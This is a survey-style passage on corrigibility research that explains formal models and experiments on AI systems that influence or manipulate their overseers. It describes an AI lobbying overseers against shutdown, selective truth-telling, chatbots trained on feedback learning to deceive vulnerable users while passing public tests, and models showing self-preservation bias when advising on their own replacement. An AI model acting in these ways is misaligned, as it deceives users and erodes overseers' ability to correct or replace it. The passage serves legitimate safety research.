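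The agent can still have an incentive to influence its overseers within those limits. In the first worked example, persuasion cut the probability that the overseers asked for a shutdown from 0.4 to 0.1. Suppose that continuing is harmful in 10% of cases and that the overseers raise false alarms in another 30%. Persuasion that removes only the false alarms leaves the overseers vigilant and raises the agent's expected reward from 6 to 8.1. The agent would use flattery as readily as evidence if both worked equally well.

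The larger problem is that the algorithm needs the human's true utility function. Vigilance depends on whether continuing is worse than stopping under that function, and caution depends on the value of shutdown under it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had this function could build an agent to maximise it, making instructions largely unnecessary. People want a corrigible agent as protection against mistakes, including mistakes in the utility function, so a method that requires the correct function isn't a satisfactory solution.

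Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that need less knowledge. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or designers could train an agent to explain what its plans would lead to. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might detect lies. For caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because the definition requires vigilance with certainty. The definition sets a goal for the methods but includes no way to measure whether they meet it.

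Even an AI that obeys shutdown requests needs a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and would achieve little if the system had already passed its work to other agents.

### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, is an attempt to avoid the need for a correct human utility function. Nayebi scores the agent on five separate things, in order of priority:

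1. **Deference.** The agent gets 1 point if it proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses up to 1 point for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets 1 point if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses up to 1 point for changing how well a set of other goals could be achieved, such as keeping the power supply intact.
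5. **The task.** It gets the value of the outcome, which lies between −B and B.

The total is a weighted sum with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. The weights must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

where c is the smallest impact penalty above zero. For example, if B is 10 and c is 0.5, the weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 are enough. A lie then costs the agent 84 points, the difference between 42 and −42. The most it could gain is 20 points on the task and 41 on low impact, so lying never pays.

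Theorem 1 applies to a single round of the off-switch game in which the two players see different things and the assistant can send messages. In this game, every optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch alone, says only true things, has the least possible impact and then does as well as it can on the task. The proof replaces each violation in a policy that breaks these rules with permitted behaviour and shows that the total score rises.

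The agent earns its points for waiting regardless of what the human knows. This avoids the effect Garber and colleagues found, where giving people more information can make an AI consult them less.

### True statements chosen for their effect

The theorem excludes lies, but an agent can also influence people by choosing which truths to tell. Suppose a coding assistant's program passed every test, but the tests don't cover the part that deletes files. Its overseers approve the program 90% of the time if the assistant reports only the test results and 60% of the time if it reports both facts. If running the program is worth 10 on the task and not running it is worth 0, the short report has an expected value of 9 and the full report 6. The assistant waits, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth with either report, so it chooses the short one for its higher expected value.

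Nayebi concedes in the proof that a truthful message can leave out crucial information, and relies on the low-impact score to prevent this. But that score measures changes in what could be achieved in the world, not what the overseers understand. Whether a message includes the crucial information or omits it, sending it doesn't affect the off switch or the power supply. In the last step of the proof, the agent chooses the permitted message with the highest expected task value, taking into account how the human will respond. An optimal agent therefore chooses which truths to tell based on how they will affect the overseers' decision. Designers could choose the other goals so that only one message had the least impact, but they would have to make sure it was the informative one.

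If the task score matched what the overseers really wanted, the agent would withhold information only when doing so helped them. But Nayebi suggests using an ordinary reward learned from feedback, and such a reward can be wrong.

Nayebi then uses Carey and Everitt's result to prove that the overseers benefit on average. The proof assumes that the overseers are vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to keep them vigilant. The same paper shows why this difference matters. If an overseer always approves an action worth −2 when shutting down would have been worth −1, an agent that satisfies the single-round corrigibility criteria carries out the action. Vigilant overseers would have to allow for selective reporting and treat silence about the tests as a warning.

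The guarantees are weaker when an agent has to learn its scores. For a single round, Theorem 2 limits the probability of failure to a multiple of the errors in learning and planning. Failure here means acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact, so misleading someone by choosing which truths to tell doesn't count.

Theorem 3 covers many rounds and needs stronger assumptions. The margins between the weights must outweigh anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Increasing the weight on deference can't achieve this if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. If each round counts less than that, a reward ten rounds away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, which would make the agent very short-sighted for long tasks. Nayebi suggests capping rewards for more patient agents.

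The multi-round guarantee of a benefit also requires the expected task value in every safe round to be at least B, the highest value possible. Every safe round would have to be worth exactly B, so the formula would allow no learning or planning error. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that a real agent will benefit people over time, even if they are vigilant.

### Helping people to correct the agent freely

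In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose giving foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots, the overriding goal of empowering their "principals", the people they answer to, to guide, correct and control them. Introducing a 2025 interview with Max Harms, Wilbin explains that earlier proposals instead tried to combine corrigibility with a useful goal such as curing cancer, and that the useful goal gives the agent reasons to resist correction.

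Harms defines a corrigible agent as one that reliably helps its principal to fix flaws in the agent and in what it does. The principal must be free to make these fixes, which means they are not handcuffed and the agent does not manipulate their values or steer their thinking away from certain options. An agent that persuades its overseers not to want a correction would not meet this definition, even if it would have accepted the correction.

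Harms tried to turn this into a formula, starting with a measure of power. A person has power, in this sense, if the world goes better by their values when they act on those values than when they act on somebody else's. Let v be the person's values and v′ a random alternative from a fixed distribution. Their power is the average over v′ of

E[v(outcome) | v′, action chosen from v] − E[v(outcome) | v′, action chosen from v′]

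In both terms, anyone who reads the person's values directly sees v′, so the difference captures only what passes through the person's actions.

Harms illustrates this with Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15%. The meal is worth 44.5 to her on average, compared with 13.3 if she ordered according to random values, so her power is the difference, about 31. Her power would be about 57 if the servants always brought what she ordered. It would be 0 if they ignored her orders and brought the food they could tell she liked best, even though she would always get pizza.

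The measure is also 0 if an AI makes Alice order pizza no matter what she wants, because her order no longer depends on her values. By the same reasoning, an AI gains nothing by getting its overseers to say "continue" regardless of what they want.

An AI could still raise a person's measured power by reshaping their values. Harms therefore multiplies the gain in power by a measure of how similar the person's values are to what they would have been had the AI done nothing:

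corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × similarity(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the do-nothing baseline, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. The formula discourages changes in values but doesn't forbid them. An agent that adds 50 points of power and reduces similarity to 0.9 scores 45, which is more than the 40 it would score by adding 40 points and leaving values alone. The formula also penalises harmless influence, such as a conversation about the history of philosophy, and it penalises the AI for preventing somebody else from manipulating the principal if that manipulation would have happened in the AI's absence.

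In *0. CAST*, Harms wrote that the measure gave a better solution to the shutdown-button problem than any he had seen, but that it almost certainly failed to capture what he meant by corrigibility. In the simple version of the problem, the agent acts, the principal gives an order, and the agent acts again. Even if the agent is nearly certain that the principal wants it to shut down, it waits for the order, because it must be able to respond to any order. It helps the principal express what they want and stops when told to.

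This agent does no useful work before the order. Harms extended the measure to many time steps and averaged over them. This could give the agent a reason to refuse a shutdown, because stopping would deprive the principal's future selves of a powerful servant.

Harms later found a worse flaw in the subtraction. Suppose Alice always orders her favourite, and the servants could also bring something inedible that anyone would value at −100. If they obey, her measured power is 80 − 13.3 ≈ 67. Now suppose they bring the inedible dish when her order matches her values, and obey otherwise. In the first term of the formula, her order of pizza matches the random apparent values one time in three, so that term is 2/3 × 80 − 1/3 × 100 = 20. In the second term, her order always matches, so that term falls to −100 and her measured power rises to 20 − (−100) = 120. Real people mostly order what they want,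 so Alice gets the inedible dish. A powerful AI that maximised this measure would similarly have a reason to ruin the world for the people it was meant to empower.

Removing the subtraction creates another problem, because an agent given an ambiguous order would then act on whatever most possible principals would want, which might include gathering power. Harms abandoned the formula but still favours the goal. He had already argued that developers should train models on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour instead of an equation. For manipulation, he would start with undisputed cases and train the model to stay passive outside them. According to Wilbin, Harms knew of effectively nobody working full-time on corrigibility.

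## When the overseers' values themselves change (2024–2026)

People's values change, and an AI can help change them. Most of the methods so far assume instead that overseers have a true wish, which an AI's influence can hide or distort. If overseers wanted an AI switched off in January and sincerely want it kept on in June, they may not be mistaken about anything, and someone has to decide which wish counts.

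In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate the choice with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant cannot respect both her earlier wishes and her present ones.

### Reward functions that can change

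AI researchers often model a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s. The world then moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the transition.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process by adding the person's cognitive state, θ. It covers everything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the AI's action can change the cognitive state as well as the world:

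T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

T is the probability of moving to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′. A person's reward function here means the scores that the best available learning method would infer from them in their current state. It can therefore change when the person learns something or gets hungry, as well as when their values change. The paper says that modeling beliefs separately would be preferable, but it expresses doubt that anyone can fully untangle them from preferences.

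A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over all steps, including steps when the person is no longer in state θ. The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural views. The two versions of Bob rate these actions as follows:

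| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his natural views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even if he becomes a believer, whereas Bob the believer always wants to see it, even if he stops believing. No policy is best for both, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, and Bob rates each step by the values he holds at that step. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing the content earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing the content earns 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

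The same numbers can describe a decision about shutdown. Each month, an AI can leave its overseers' views alone or lobby them to believe that nobody should ever switch it off. At first, they rate a month of lobbying at −100 and a month without it at 10. Once the AI has persuaded them, they rate a month of lobbying at 100 and a month without it at −100, because their old doubts would return. Over a year, leaving them alone every month earns 12 × 10 = 120, and lobbying every month earns −100 + 11 × 100 = 1,000.

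This AI doesn't need to lie, and it would stop if anyone asked. From the second month on, its overseers can know exactly what it has done and approve of it. They may even be vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense if judged by their new values, since by those values continuing is better than shutdown. They are not vigilant by their old values, because they no longer ask for a shutdown when those values would favor one. The vigilance condition therefore can't be applied until somebody chooses which values to use.

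### The same numbers, with the opposite verdict

Most people would say natural Bob's view should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues test this intuition with the example of Diana, who is tired and has an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge at −100 while she is tired, but once she has energy she rates it at 100 and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired.

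Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people would side with Diana as she is after the AI changes her. A formula that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike, so if the right answers differ, it gets at least one wrong. Designers could describe each case more fully, but according to the paper, they probably couldn't include everything morally relevant. An AI that wins over frightened overseers might resemble either Diana's trainer or Bob's recommender, and the overseers' ratings before and after wouldn't show which.

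Someone who defends using ratings as they arrive could reply that if the ratings are right, converting Bob is best because he gains far more than he loses. This assumes that we can add up ratings from different versions of a person on one scale, which philosophers dispute. If natural Bob exaggerated his ratings to protect himself from conversion, Bob the believer could exaggerate his too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

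Adding up the ratings a person gives at each step can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they rate these at 25 and 20. Both versions would rather the AI left them alone. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns the AI 15, but influencing them twice and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An AI could similarly gain by making its overseers give higher ratings, whatever they thought of the change.

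### The cost of keeping to the first wish

One remedy is to judge everything by the person's initial reward function, so that the AI gains nothing by making Bob easier to please. The AI then leaves Bob alone if he starts with his natural views, but keeps showing him conspiracy content if he starts as a believer. If he happens to regain his natural views, it converts him back. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in, after the worry that advanced AI could freeze a society's values.

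Lock-in can mean that an AI discounts a later shutdown request made for good reasons. Suppose that at launch overseers rate each month of running at 10 and each month of being switched off at 0. After six months, they have come to care about being able to do the work themselves, so they now rate each month of running at −20 and ask the AI to stop. An AI that still uses the launch ratings values six more months of running at 60 and stopping at 0, so it gains by persuading them to return to their old view.

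This problem is less serious if the overseers have only discovered a new fact, such as a dangerous fault. A reward function that scores the fault's consequences could favour stopping without any change in values. But a reward model learned at launch may reflect the overseers' mistaken belief that the system was sound. Periodically retraining it on new ratings won't necessarily help, because if the AI has kept the overseers' views from changing, they will give the same ratings again.

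Serving a person's initial wish doesn't always preserve it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet, and keeps encouraging him even after the ambition has disappeared and he rates every step at −10.

### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

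Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which settles differently who scores what the AI does. The table gives the best policy under each when Bob starts with his natural views and Derek with his ambition:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the AI does to Bob | What the AI does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
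| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Converts him | Encourages poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging every step | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the AI hasn't altered how their views develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
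| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward encourages influence even more than real-time reward does, because it ignores the person's earlier preferences. An AI with this objective converts Bob even if it acts only once. Standard chatbot training on human feedback is similar, since people judge an answer after reading it. Such training may reward flattery, an authoritative tone or omissions if these make people like the answer.

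Natural shifts reward is a form of the counterfactual wish with inaction as the baseline. It lets people's views develop, so it avoids simple lock-in, but it ignores any improvement the AI helps them make. It can also reward influence, as it does with Derek. He would have kept his ambition without the AI, so that ambition still justifies the life he hates.

Constrained real-time reward rules out influence completely by allowing only policies under which people's cognitive states develop just as they would have without the AI. The drawback is that the AI must be extremely cautious. If beliefs count as part of the cognitive state, the AI is not even allowed to tell its overseers that their shutdown button is broken, unless they would have found out anyway.

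Myopic reward makes the AI less capable and still leaves it some incentives to influence people, because some influence raises reward immediately. How well privileged reward works depends on which version of people's values the designers choose. Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster is one such choice. Even a well-chosen version can give the AI a reason to turn people into someone else, as in the example of Derek's ambition.

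ParetoUD, one of the authors' own proposals, allows influence only if nobody the person could become would object. UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy π meets this condition if, compared with the policy of doing nothing, π₀,

E_π[Σ R_θ] ≥ E_π₀[Σ R_θ] for every reachable θ

The AI then chooses a policy that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook or a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

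With Bob, the AI can only do nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies the condition, so ParetoUD would often recommend it in practice. The condition also gives a veto to versions of the overseers who would exist only if the AI manipulated them. Suppose today's overseers would value a report of a fault at 5, while overseers whom the AI had made fanatically loyal would value it at −5. ParetoUD would then forbid the report, even if the AI never made anyone loyal.

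The other seven objectives can all lead to policies that some version of the person would rate below having no AI. The paper's examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designers know every reward function and how the AI's actions change it. They show that these failures are possible, but not how often they would occur.

### Planning further ahead

Designers could try to keep the real-time objective and shorten the AI's planning horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up ratings. In the shutdown example, the AI lobbies its overseers if it plans three months ahead, but not if it plans only two months ahead.

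Carroll, Foote and colleagues define an AI as having an incentive for influence when every optimal policy changes how the person's cognitive states develop, compared with doing nothing. This is broader than the instrumental control incentive defined earlier, because it includes side effects from which the AI gains nothing. They find that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps, and gives the AI more time to make up for any reward it loses by influencing someone. But a longer horizon can also take in later losses that outweigh what the AI gains from the influence.

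Their Theorem 1 concerns the second effect in finite, deterministic processes with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the best long-run average rating is higher with the change than without it, then every optimal policy under real-time reward causes the change once the horizon is long enough. Making such an agent more patient therefore doesn't, by itself, stop it from changing its overseers' values.

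Clickbait illustrates the third effect. It gets a click now but disappoints users, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a system with a longer horizon might learn to form addictive habits in users, so the change could replace one kind of influence with another.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video service always picks the next video that it predicts will lead to the most viewing time over the whole session. It makes one choice at a time, but the prediction includes the effects of later choices. The paper shows that if the service keeps retraining on the results and its predictions become accurate enough, it converges on the best long-term policy. Similarly, an AI that chose each message by how likely the message was to keep its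 overseers' support for a year would have a long horizon, even if it planned only one message at a time.

### Education or manipulation

These objectives would be easier to repair if designers could specify which changes in people's values are legitimate. This is hard because teachers and therapists also change people on purpose, often at the request of the people being changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at how a change came about. A person's moral choices may drift because they have stopped weighing all the information, in which case an AI should perhaps ignore the drift. But the person may instead have been working out what they think, and then their later choices deserve more weight. The choices can look the same in both cases, so designers need to understand the process that produced them.

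In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that manipulation has a precise definition, or at least one useful for building safe AI. He thinks people distinguish advice from manipulation by tracing an action back to somebody's free will. If a woman presses a button because a man lied to her about what it does, we treat the press as his doing. If an AI talks its overseers out of wanting to shut it down, we similarly feel that it has undermined their will.

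Byrnes objects that this way of thinking treats people's wants as though nothing caused them. An AI that understood people well would know that even their deepest wants have causes, including what it says to them, so the distinction between counsel and manipulation would give it little guidance. People also call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

One of several substitutes Byrnes considers for the intuitive idea is Harms's penalty for changing people's values, but Byrnes points out that even plain facts can change what a person wants. This objection is weaker if the penalty covers only basic values. Learning that a shop is closed changes a customer's plans without changing what they care about, though learning how a farm treats its animals might change both.

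A second option is to count influence as counsel if it moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good circumstances. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doesn't know what training would give an AI such an abstract motive.

A third is an AI that supplies information without trying to make people want anything in particular. This fits the intuitive idea well and is close to the causal methods that remove the reward for influence. Byrnes rejects it because an advanced AI would be most useful for explaining new and difficult truths, including those about AI safety, and it can't do that well without caring whether people understand. Beliefs and wants are so entangled that an AI trying to shape what people believe is also partly trying to shape what they want.

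Designers could reward an AI for how accurate its overseers' beliefs are, regardless of what the overseers then decide. The designers would need an independent check on the facts, because an AI that sincerely believed a false theory would also work hard to explain it.

An AI could learn from people which conversations they consider good and bad, without a general definition of either. Byrnes worries that the AI's influence can gradually shift people's judgement. He is writing about future AI with motives loosely modelled on human ones, and he makes no claim about language models.

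The more persuasive an AI is, the less a ban on crude methods achieves. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable one-hour conversation, and concludes that no behaviour would then be corrigible. Armstrong argues that, outside a few simple cases, a strong form of corrigibility requires designers to work out human values first. Christiano agreed in a comment that nobody had yet defined a useful concept of corrigibility or found training that would ensure it.

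Carroll, Foote and colleagues are more hopeful. They note that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves, so AI assistants might too. But when people misjudge what counts as help, the damage is limited because they can rarely change one another's values at will, whereas an AI like the one Armstrong imagines could.

### Preferences about one's own change

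People also have preferences about how they change, which researchers call meta-preferences. Someone may want to become more patient, for example, or may not want an advertiser to shape their tastes. In a dynamic-reward process, a reward function scores the AI's actions but not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that filling it might help show which influence is legitimate.

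Kanwal and Tran take up the idea in their 2026 proposal. Their AI tries to improve a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, but may use only policies that respect limits on how the person changes. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to lasting values, and they suggest five limits:

1. Inner coherence: the AI may allow only so much conflict between the layers.
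2. Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
3. Bounded influence: the person's preferences may move only so far from the baseline.
4. Epistemic integrity: the AI must not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

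The overseers who came to welcome the AI's lobbying could pass several of these tests. Looking back, they endorse what happened. Their wants, goals and values may be in complete harmony, and the AI may have told them nothing false. Excluding their conversion therefore depends mainly on the third limit, which compares average preferences under the AI's policy π and the baseline policy π₀. If d is a measure of distance, the gap at time t is

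Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The gaps must add up to no more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed δ.

Suppose we measure the overseers' preferences by the probability that they would ask for a shutdown, which is 0.4 under the baseline. If B is 0.6 and δ is 0.1, the AI may hold that probability at 0.35 for a whole year, since twelve monthly shifts of 0.05 add up to 0.6. The limit keeps the influence small, but an AI that would rather keep running still has an incentive to use up its budget.

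Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline at each moment, so the AI could make the largest permitted shift in a single step. The comparison also uses averages, which might not move at all if the AI made its overseers much keener on shutdown in half of all cases and much less keen in the other half. The agent that swapped its goals before a game of chess exploited a similar weakness in unriggable learning.

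Meta-preferences can also change. Natural Bob doesn't want to become a believer, and Bob the believer doesn't want to go back, so their preferences about change conflict just as their ratings do. Kanwal and Tran fix the limits in advance instead of asking each Bob, but this leaves the choice of limits to the designers. They present their five limits as one possible set that reflects moral choices, and they don't settle how to measure the distances or how large the budgets should be. They also argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so the strictest limits would apply to an AI that people consult every day and that adapts to each of them.

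## Experiments on models that influence people, and on models asked about their own replacement (2024–2026)

The theorems so far describe agents that choose the best policy for a known objective. Training gives a language model tendencies that nobody specified, so researchers have to test whether it influences people. A test may show that a model changes what people do, or only that its advice is biased. To show an incentive, researchers have to vary how much influencing someone would advance the model's objective and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

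### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

Developers usually train chatbots on judgements from paid annotators, but thumbs-up ratings from users are free and show what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model would learn from such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies as those users would. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

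The researchers chose four situations in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating:

| Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit the user wants to continue | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of the booking |
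| Advice on trying something risky | A pleasant experience after going ahead | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model gave few harmful replies at the start, apart from some risky advice and a good deal of political flattery. Within a few rounds, it was giving harmful replies regularly in all four situations.

The booking task is a small version of the problem that Yudkowsky described in 2016, in which an AI gets its user to give it easier instructions. The user can't see that the booking tool has returned an error, and is unhappy to hear about it. The model learned several replies, including asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If the user gives up the trip, the model no longer has to provide a ticket that it can't book.

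In the risky-advice task, the user makes a decision after the model replies and before giving a rating. For example, a user may be unsure whether to try smoking. If the model talks them into it, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to make users much more likely to take such risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for every user to enjoy the harmful choice.

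### Finding the users who can be influenced

Because many people would rate a therapist poorly for encouraging an addiction, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users rewarded good advice, and their descriptions suggested that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and advise everyone else properly, and it did so even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

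Even such a small group can affect training. Suppose users give 1 point to a reply they like and 0 to one they don't. A chatbot that gives everybody good advice averages 0.98, and one that encourages everybody averages 0.02. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each the reply it likes averages 1. That is only 0.02 more than giving everybody good advice, but the ratings don't penalize treating the groups differently, so training that keeps raising the average will eventually produce a chatbot that does so.

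The model's behaviour changes with what each group rewards, which is good evidence that it is responding to an incentive. An AI with several overseers could similarly treat most of them honestly and try to persuade only the one most likely to give way.

The targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored about the same as the original on public tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests don't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies.

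### Repairs that hid the problem

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of it, the harmful replies in the therapy task hardly decreased. But the model did better on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those would have thought the repair had worked.

They then added a step before training, in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed any it judged harmful. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter mostly failed to recognise as harmful. Soares and colleagues had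 predicted that penalties for manipulation would fail in this way.

Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to a gameable user, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. It was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit, and in rare cases it wrote down a harmful motive without that justification. Williams and colleagues hesitate to call this intention, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

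The same harmful behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. But the conversations were only one or two turns long. Training on up to ten turns was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. The study therefore provides little evidence about slow influence, such as a gradual change in what people value.

It also involved no real users. For evidence about people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect real users to be easier to exploit than paid annotators, because a chatbot usually has some information about its user but none about the annotator.

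Since then, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) has reported a milder form of the problem in a chatbot with real users. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these predictions agreed well with the developers' usual measure of quality. But users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the thumbs-up predictor learned to favour flattery. Users also tended not to rate clarifying questions, so it favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.

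The team decided not to train the chatbot directly on these predictions and now uses them only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers. This reduces the pressure to please users but doesn't remove it, because a flattering answer can still rank higher. The findings concern biases in the ratings and don't show that the chatbot changed what anyone wanted.

### Asking a model whether to replace it

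A company might ask an AI system for advice about replacing it. If the advice favours keeping the system without good reason, the system could influence the decision without disobeying anyone. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models for this bias.

The experiment used 1,000 generated scenarios, each with a deployed AI system and a candidate to replace it. Each scenario gives both systems' scores on three to five standard benchmarks. The candidate's average score is always higher, by up to 5 percentage points. The model under test judges every scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate, with the same scores both times.

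Advice to keep the deployed system isn't necessarily biased, since a small improvement may not be worth the trouble of switching. But the right decision shouldn't depend on which system gives the advice. The two answers can combine in four ways:

| Advice as the deployed system | Advice as the candidate | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Replace | Consistent |
| Keep | Keep | Consistent |
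| Keep | Replace | Self-preservation |
| Replace | Keep | Self-deprecation |

The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model argues for itself in both roles:

SPR = (1/N) × Σ_i 1[keep as deployed, replace as candidate]

N is the number of scenarios, and the bracket is 1 when both answers in scenario i fit the description and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.2's rate was 61.3%. If a company always followed the model's advice, about 613 of the 1,000 decisions would depend on whether the company had consulted the model as the deployed system or as the candidate.

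A model that chose each answer by coin toss would have a rate of 25%, so some reversals could be noise. But it would also show self-deprecation 25% of the time, which Migliarini and colleagues found to be extremely rare. Noise therefore can't explain most of the reversals.

The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. These ten show the spread, alongside each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test:

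| Model | Self-preservation rate | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 83.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.9% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% | 90.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% | 35.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% | 85.7% |

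More capable models weren't reliably less biased. The rate tripled between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, and their rates could be quite different.

### Where the bias appears

The models reversed their advice most often when the candidate was only slightly better. In the role of the deployed system, they rejected the candidate because of switching costs, operational risks or the value of proven reliability, none of which the scenario mentioned. In the role of the candidate, they dismissed such costs and described the same small gain as a critical advantage. As the gap between the systems grew, models in the deployed role accepted replacement more often, and the reversal rate fell. Roughly half of the scenarios had a gap of less than 2 points, so the overall reversal rates depend partly on how many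 close decisions the researchers included.

Migliarini and colleagues also asked each model to compare the systems as an outside judge, to separate bias from ordinary caution. When the gap between the systems was small, models often preferred to keep the deployed system as neutral judges, much as they did in the deployed role. When the gap was larger, they chose the candidate as judges, but the more biased models still resisted replacement in the deployed role. Across all scenarios, the models' neutral judgments were consistently in agreement with their answers in the candidate role. For the most biased models, these judgments agreed only weakly with their answers in the deployed role or tended to disagree. The inconsistency therefore comes mainly from resistance to replacement, although preferring to keep the old system is reasonable in many of the closest cases.

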